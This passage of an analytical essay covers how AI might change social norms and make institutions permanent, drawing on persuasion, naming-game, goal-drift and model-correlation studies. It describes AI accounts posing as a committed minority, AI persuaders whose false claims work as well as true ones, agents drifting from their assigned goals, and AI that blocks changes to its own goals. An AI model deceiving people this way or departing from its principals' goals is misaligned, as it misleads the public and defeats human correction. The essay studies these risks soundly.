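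Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring about 300 women for a day. The women could phone people from home or interview them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Eighteen per cent chose the malls, but the figure was 33 per cent among women who were first told that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women's work.

Even anonymously, the men might have given the answer they thought researchers wanted, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked with a *list experiment*. Some men saw a list of policy positions and said only how many they agreed with. Others did the same with a list that also included the statement about women. If the first group agrees with 1.6 positions on average and the second with 2.4, then 80 per cent must agree with the added statement, although no individual has revealed his view. The real result was also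 80 per cent. Methods like this can reveal, without surveillance, some of what people hide.

Saudi women's participation in the workforce roughly doubled over the next few years. The government was also removing legal restrictions on women, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from corrected beliefs. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's work, but finds markedly different patterns for questions about the effect on families. Correcting one belief may therefore leave closely related ones unchanged.

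The correction helped because the truth was encouraging. If only 20 per cent of the men had supported women's work, publishing the figure would probably have strengthened the old norm. *The curse of good intentions* (Cheeseman and Peiffer, 2021) found a similar effect when it tested five messages about corruption in Lagos, Nigeria. Participants heard a message and then played a game for real money, in which they could bribe the referee to beat a rival. The messages mostly failed to discourage bribery, and U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports that three of the five encouraged it.

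A campaign against corruption also reminds people that corruption is common. Someone who believes everybody else pays bribes may conclude that refusing would only put them at a disadvantage. In Lagos, the effect of anti-corruption messages depended on how widespread people already thought corruption was. A message about its cost to taxpayers reduced bribery, but only among people who didn't think corruption was pervasive. AI could make it cheap to tailor the message to each person, but it would first have to learn what each person believed, and people who compared their messages might trust the campaign less.

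### A committed quarter

A determined minority may overturn a norm even when most people are content with it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs named a face in a photograph, earning money if they gave the same name and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always gave the same alternative name, whatever it cost them.

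In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up a quarter or more, most of the other players switched to it, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups of the same size, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

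Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model it depends on how many past meetings people remember, and it rises somewhat when people favour the old convention for its own sake. Their players also had no reason to care which name won. A norm about women's work or religious dress affects people's faith, income and standing, so they may not give it up just to match the person in front of them.

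AI accounts could serve as the committed minority. In an online forum with 900 human members, 300 AI accounts would make up a quarter of the total, and they could repeat the same view indefinitely. Centola and colleagues note that the Chinese government already pays people to steer discussions on social media. But forum members can ignore or block an account, whereas players in the experiment had to interact with whomever they met. And if members discovered the fake accounts, they would know that the new view had less support than it seemed.

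### What AI can do to opinion

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI could be more persuasive than a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people in the UK typed messages to a persuader without being told whether it was human or AI. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

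| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

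The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A director who cared only about results would therefore have little reason to insist on accuracy.

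Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after they had discussed a policy. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Some changes in belief may last better. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

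The fading matters less in an election, where a campaign needs people's support on one day, than for a norm, which has to last for years. Repeated conversations might sustain a new opinion, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test that. Their participants also chose to take part for pay, and few people outside an experiment will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments.

### From a changed mind to a changed norm

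Persuading someone helps change a social norm only if that person keeps the new opinion and expresses it or acts on it where others can see. Others then have to notice the change, conclude that it is not just one person's eccentricity, and revise their view of what people will approve of. If enough of them change their own behaviour, those who still follow the old norm begin to stand out.

Many people who are privately persuaded to reject a norm later lose the new view or never voice it. Suppose an AI privately persuades 1,000 of a town's 10,000 adults that parents shouldn't hit their children. If their opinions fade at the rate Hackenburg's team measured, about 150 will still hold the new view ten months later. If one in five of those says so in front of other people, only 30 will have supported it publicly, and everybody else will have little reason to think the norm has changed.

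A director could improve the odds by concentrating the effort. If all 30 people are among the 120 parents at one school, they make up a quarter of the parents there, and the new norm might take hold at the school and spread from it. Or the director could find out what people already think. If 6,000 adults in the town privately disapprove of hitting children, a poll that everybody trusts could do more than the 1,000 conversations, without changing anybody's opinion.

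Private conversations with an AI have a particular weakness as a way to change social norms, because people can't see who else the AI has persuaded. Around 1900, Chinese campaigners against foot-binding solved this problem with public pledges. Families promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that stopped binding on its own might have left its daughter unable to marry, but the pledges meant she could marry a son from another family that had stopped.

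AI could organise such pledges on a much larger scale. It could ask people in confidence how many others would have to join before they did, and announce the change only once enough had agreed. This would solve the problem in Granovetter's second crowd, where nobody would join a lone rioter but all 100 would act if each knew that the other 99 would. The method works only if people answer truthfully and trust whoever collects the answers. Few people would risk signing up under a repressive government, which could use the list of pledges to identify dissidents.

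### When opponents use the same tools

A director would rarely be the only one with a persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss contests between rivals with equal access but didn't test one. In the simplest case, opposing effects would subtract. If each side's AI moves the people it reaches by 13 points, and one side reaches 60 per cent of the population while the other reaches 30 per cent, average opinion moves about four points towards the first side. Reach would then matter more than persuasive skill, which would favour governments and companies that control what people see. Real effects may not simply subtract, because people who have heard both sides may become harder to move or stop listening.

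If both sides rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigns that can't afford canvassers. A director who had expected the public to stay passive would then face far more opponents than planned.

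Defenders of an old norm may have the easier task, because they don't have to persuade the whole society if they can keep a few early movers quiet. In the square, one person who waited for two others to join instead of one was enough to stop the riot. An AI that could identify the people most likely to start a change would be as useful to an employer or secret police force that wanted to warn them off as it would be to a reformer. Where a change has very wide support, though, others will soon replace anyone they silence.

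### Norms that nobody directs

Norms also form without anyone trying to create them, and this can now happen among AI systems. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. Randomly paired copies each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, the groups settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

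The agents also developed a preference that none of them had at the start. Choosing between the letters Q and M, an agent with no memory picked each about half the time, yet the group settled on M more often than Q. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents reacted when their choices didn't match. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this accumulated over repeated meetings. Testing each agent on its own before the game would have found no bias.

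A committed minority could also overturn these conventions, but the size it needed varied between models. Copies of one model switched to their favoured letter when 2 per cent of the agents insisted on it, while copies of another kept their favoured letter until 67 per cent insisted on the alternative. A director who had learned how to change conventions among copies of one model could be badly wrong about another model.

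Critics have objected that the models may have read about such games in their training data, and that an agent repeating a successful word is a trivial result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Ashery's team, answers that such repetition would not explain why individually unbiased agents favour particular letters as a group, or why small minorities can overturn a convention. The large differences between models also make it less likely that they are simply repeating published results. But the experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024 on meaningless letters, so they are weak evidence of how newer agents would settle a dispute over money or rules.

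AI assistants could also make people's habits more alike without anyone intending it. More than a billion people use them, and many ask the same questions about how to apologise, what to give at a wedding or whether to report a colleague. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more similar to one another. The following year, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. Nobody has yet shown a comparable effect on social norms, which are harder to measure than writing style.

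An assistant could influence norms more directly by telling people what others do. If it told everyone in a city that wedding guests usually give £100, many would give £100, and its answer would become true. People would still ask friends and relatives, and some groups keep their own customs because outsiders don't share them. But if a company changed its model's answer, millions of people would get different advice on the same day, perhaps without the company noticing. An assistant could also mislead people about what others think. Most Saudi men privately had no objection to women working, but an assistant that relied on what they said in public could have told each of them that the others disapproved.

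## Making an institution last

A reform can succeed at every earlier step and still not last. In 1919 the United States amended its Constitution to ban the sale of alcohol, which required the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the amendment, said in 1930 that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

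*Lock-in* is a state in which an important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. A government with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about even odds of lasting 69 years. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 1.4 million. No government has lasted anywhere near that long, but some writers think advanced AI could make it possible.

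### The case for permanence

The strongest case that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make an institution last comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that people could store even very detailed values without loss, and that institutions run by AI could pursue those values competently and faithfully. If such an institution also had uncontested power, they argue, it could stop anyone from disrupting it and last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

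The argument depends on three demanding conditions. AI must do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, although it need not be superintelligent. Somebody must have solved the *alignment problem* of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must have agreed to set up and arm the institution. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that an AI would keep its goals as it learned.

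The claim about storage is the easiest to accept. Suppose a computer holds a single binary digit, and each year damage has a one in a thousand chance of flipping it. If the institution keeps three copies and resets them every year to match the majority, it loses the digit only when at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about three in a million. With seven copies, it is about one in 29 billion. The copies have to be in different places, because one fire could otherwise destroy them all.

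Preserving a text does not preserve how people interpret it. The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches has had the same wording since 1791, but in 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line was not a search, and in 1967 it abandoned that view. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing minds as well as texts. An institution's founders could spend years explaining to an AI how they would settle difficult cases, and later generations could consult it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution. But someone would have to explain telephones to an AI version of Madison, and its answer about wiretapping might depend on whether they compared a call to a sealed letter or to a conversation in the street.

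### What has brought governments down

Every past government has changed or fallen. Finnveden and colleagues attribute this mainly to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology and rebellion. They argue that AI could weaken each of these causes, so the historical record may count less against plans for permanence than it seems to.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A world government would face no foreign armies. The argument requires only that the world could form such a government if enough of the world wanted one. Its members would also have no other countries to compare it with unfavorably. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

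Caplan also thought that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor denounced him. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep spare copies of them. Longer human lives might matter less than Caplan's view suggests, because Anders Sandberg estimated that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they grow old, while those who die in office leave room for new ideas.

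New technology has changed values as well as weapons, as when printing helped Protestantism spread. AI would probably speed up such changes at first, and they would stop on their own only once people had made all the major inventions. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could survive these changes even before then, because no invention would help a weak group enough to overtake it. Their main doubt is about computer security, since one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

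Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials stop obeying. Loyal AI systems in those roles would keep obeying, and they could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that assigning one human-level AI to watch each person would eventually take only a small part of a rich society's output.

The argument changes if several such institutions survive side by side. In response to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, in which MacAskill summarizes his paper, a reader asked whether conflict between the institutions would bring natural selection back. The paper allows for a lasting balance if defending territory stays much easier than attacking it, as it might between distant star systems. But MacAskill also notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

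### Safeguards against drift

*Value drift* is a gradual change in the goals that a person, an AI or an institution pursues. Error correction protects stored values from damage, but an AI that reads them and reasons correctly may still change its goals because of what it learns. Much weaker systems already show some evidence of this. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted to some degree during long tasks with pressure to pursue other goals.

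Newer AI agents are better at keeping to their goals under pressure, but they can still drift by relying on the work of an agent that drifted before them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, only the oldest model drifted. But when newer models took over the fund and read the old model's record, several kept prioritising emissions cuts, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. In a harder version, some models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares the fund already held. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their behaviour varied with the task and the wording of the instructions, so the results don't show how often advanced AI would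 drift.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards. An institution could often reset its AI systems to earlier, thoroughly tested versions, so that a system handling tax returns would start every morning from the same state. For a new or important decision, it could start fresh copies with the founders' values and tell them only what they needed to know. It could give each copy the evidence in a different order, let the copies discuss the case, and then adopt the majority's view. Systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, could work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less opportunity to drift.

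The value of a majority vote depends on why the copies drift. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of drifting from the founders' values on a hard case. In the middle row of the table, there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw misleads every copy at once, and the rest of the drift is independent.

| Cause of drift | One copy | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
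| Half from a shared flaw | 10% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If five copies with independent errors decided by majority vote, there would be a 58 per cent chance of at least one wrong decision in 100 hard cases. This is easy to fix by adding copies, since a majority of 15 would go wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. But adding copies does not help if they all share the same flaw.

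Copies of today's models make many of the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. The measured correlation between any two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70. N copies are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4, and by this formula even a million would be equivalent to hardly more. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6 per cent of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2 per cent.

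An institution could use models from several developers instead. When Begin and colleagues mixed two families of models, ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Larger commercial models may be more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, so better AI may not make votes safer.

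A test on legal questions comes closest to interpreting a constitution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

All these tests concern facts, forecasts or law, so they don't measure how similarly the copies' values would change. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random. Using different models would also lose some precision, because each might start with its own reading of what the founders wanted. Resetting can't correct a mistake made at the start, so if the original AI misunderstood what the founders meant by a fair trial, every reset would restore that misunderstanding.

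### Keeping a goal and getting a result

An institution can keep its goal for centuries and still fail to bring about the society its founders wanted. Suppose founders who have lived through a famine want every child to grow up healthy, and require the state to subsidize sugar and fat. Three centuries later, food is plentiful and children fall ill from eating too much of both. An AI that followed the founders' rule would continue the subsidy, while one that pursued their aim could end it. The second AI would have to find out what makes children healthy and how people would respond to higher sugar prices.

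The claim that AI could pursue values "competently" is weaker than it sounds. Finnveden and colleagues define competence as acting at least as well as an exceptionally able and motivated person. They allow for mistakes, as long as they are accidents and not attempts to undermine the institution. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether an institution would survive. But able and motivated people have designed many reforms that failed, and a mistake that makes citizens miserable may not threaten an institution with complete military control.

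Several of the forces that used to bring down governments also exposed their problems. The foreign prosperity that discouraged Soviet officials was evidence that their economy worked badly. A world government would have no foreign countries to compare itself with, so to discover its mistakes it would have to let its regions try some policies it believed were wrong.

New generations bring a similar benefit. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on young people who form their views afresh, and that a society able to choose its children's values might lose this source of progress. He expects a future dictator would design a population that liked the regime. Such people would never rebel, so the ruler would hardly need to watch them, but he couldn't learn from their contentment whether he governed well.

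### An institution that keeps learning

An institution that has to produce good results must keep learning, and some of what it learns will affect what its goal means. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing too. Then mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. An institution founded in 1900 to protect every living person would have had to decide whether such a patient was still alive, a question its founders had never needed to ask.

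Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to recognise drift in such cases. One is to give a less informed copy a short, faithful summary of what the better-informed copy now wants, and see whether the less informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken. Another is to check whether the copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in different orders.

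The summary test does not reliably distinguish drift from progress. A copy from 1900 might be appalled to hear that doctors remove organs from a body with a beating heart. The institution could teach the copy about ventilators and brain death, but the more the copy learned, the less independent a check it would be. The problem is worse for moral views. Many of the men who wrote the US Constitution owned slaves, and a council of faithful copies of them could well have classed abolition as drift.

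A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such dilemmas. It could keep disturbing arguments away from its AI systems, stop research in philosophy and, at the extreme, halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about millions of years of stability on Earth because that would be compatible with complete stagnation. They add that institutions which investigate ethics freely might all end up with similar values, so founders could not lock in whatever values they liked.

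The claim is therefore strongest for an institution willing to stop learning. It remains plausible for one that learns only how to reach its goal, for example by developing better vaccines. It is weakest for one that also keeps checking whether it has understood its goal correctly, because it may end up changing what its founders wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that an intelligence needs a variety of values to stay adaptable in an unpredictable world. This is a good reason to expect an institution with one fixed goal to govern badly, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall, since a dominant institution could survive despite adapting poorly.

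An institution that learns would also want to replace its AI with better versions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers building AI that refuses to help create a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantees. If each replacement had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the guarantees, they would survive 100 replacements about 37 per cent of the time. The method would also suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which they would need if they found they had chosen the wrong ones.

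### From ten years to for ever

An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". After 20 stages the government would have ruled for more than ten million years. If each stage had a 10 per cent risk of failure, the government would have only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long, and its chances would keep falling with further stages. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling indefinitely. To last indefinitely, then, the government would have to make each extension much safer than the last, even though each covers twice as many years.

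MacAskill cares more about *path dependence*, where a lasting outcome depends on events that could easily have gone differently, than about whether a state of the world is impossible to leave. For example, an AI-enforced world constitution might look quite different if China wrote it instead of the United States. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates how much a feature of the world matters from how long it lasts and how far it depended on a particular decision. A constitution could last a million years even though its authors made little difference, because any other likely author would have written a similar one.

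MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how well the long-run future goes, though this is his judgement rather than a calculation. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always comes to rest. However, a roulette wheel stops because of friction, and he has to argue separately that AI would have a similar effect on society.

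Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the society has about a 63 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years. But if it also has a one in a thousand chance each year of leaving, it will spend only half its time there in the long run. The argument works only if the chance of leaving is almost zero, which is disputed.

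### Room for correction

The tools that could make a good rule permanent would work equally well for a bad one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that countries could set up an AI-enforced agreement that would persist even if both sides came to regret it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for a particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

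One remedy is to give laws and institutions an expiry date. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, by which time, he calculated, about half of the adults alive at its adoption would have died. Madison replied that regular expiry could leave a country without a government between constitutions and would make property insecure. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years, or after a set amount of computing has taken place, since AI could bring about a great deal of change in a few years.

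Expiry dates can also make countries more willing to sign an agreement. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and MacAskill reports that their being temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. The drawback is that good rules can expire too. A rule with a 95 per cent chance of renewal every 20 years has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting two centuries.

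Amendment rules let people correct a mistake without waiting for a deadline, but strict ones give small groups a veto. Any thirteen American states can block a constitutional amendment, and fewer than one American in twenty lives in the thirteen least populous. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amending a few principles, including human dignity and democratic government. This protects the democratic process through which Germans can change almost everything else. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think it might be good to have institutions that can be changed only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection.

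Even a permanent voting system may need correcting, and the people with votes may not want to correct it. In 1959 two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum refused to give women the vote in national elections. Women didn't get it until 1971, when men voted again. Advanced AI would raise a similar question, whether AI systems should have rights, and MacAskill lists it among the questions people don't yet know enough to settle permanently.

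An institution can also divide control so that no single body can change a rule or block a change on its own. Suppose three bodies judge each proposed change independently, and each approves 90 per cent of needed changes and 10 per cent of harmful ones.

| Approval required | Needed changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
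| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree blocks nearly every harmful change, but also more than a quarter of the needed ones. Requiring two out of three is a much better compromise here. But if all three bodies relied on the same AI adviser, much of the advantage of having three would disappear. MacAskill suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that several branches of government oversee it. This would help only to the extent that the suppliers' systems really differed.

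How permanent a rule should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do before anyone reversed it. A country can bring back a useful tax that lapsed by accident, but if a ban on weapons capable of ending civilisation lapsed for a year, it might not get the chance to restore it. A near-permanent rule therefore makes more sense for the weapons ban.

An expiry date also works only if somebody is independent enough to refuse a renewal. In 27 BC the Roman Senate gave Augustus command of Rome's most important military provinces for ten years. The Senate renewed the grant every time it ran out, until he died in AD 14.
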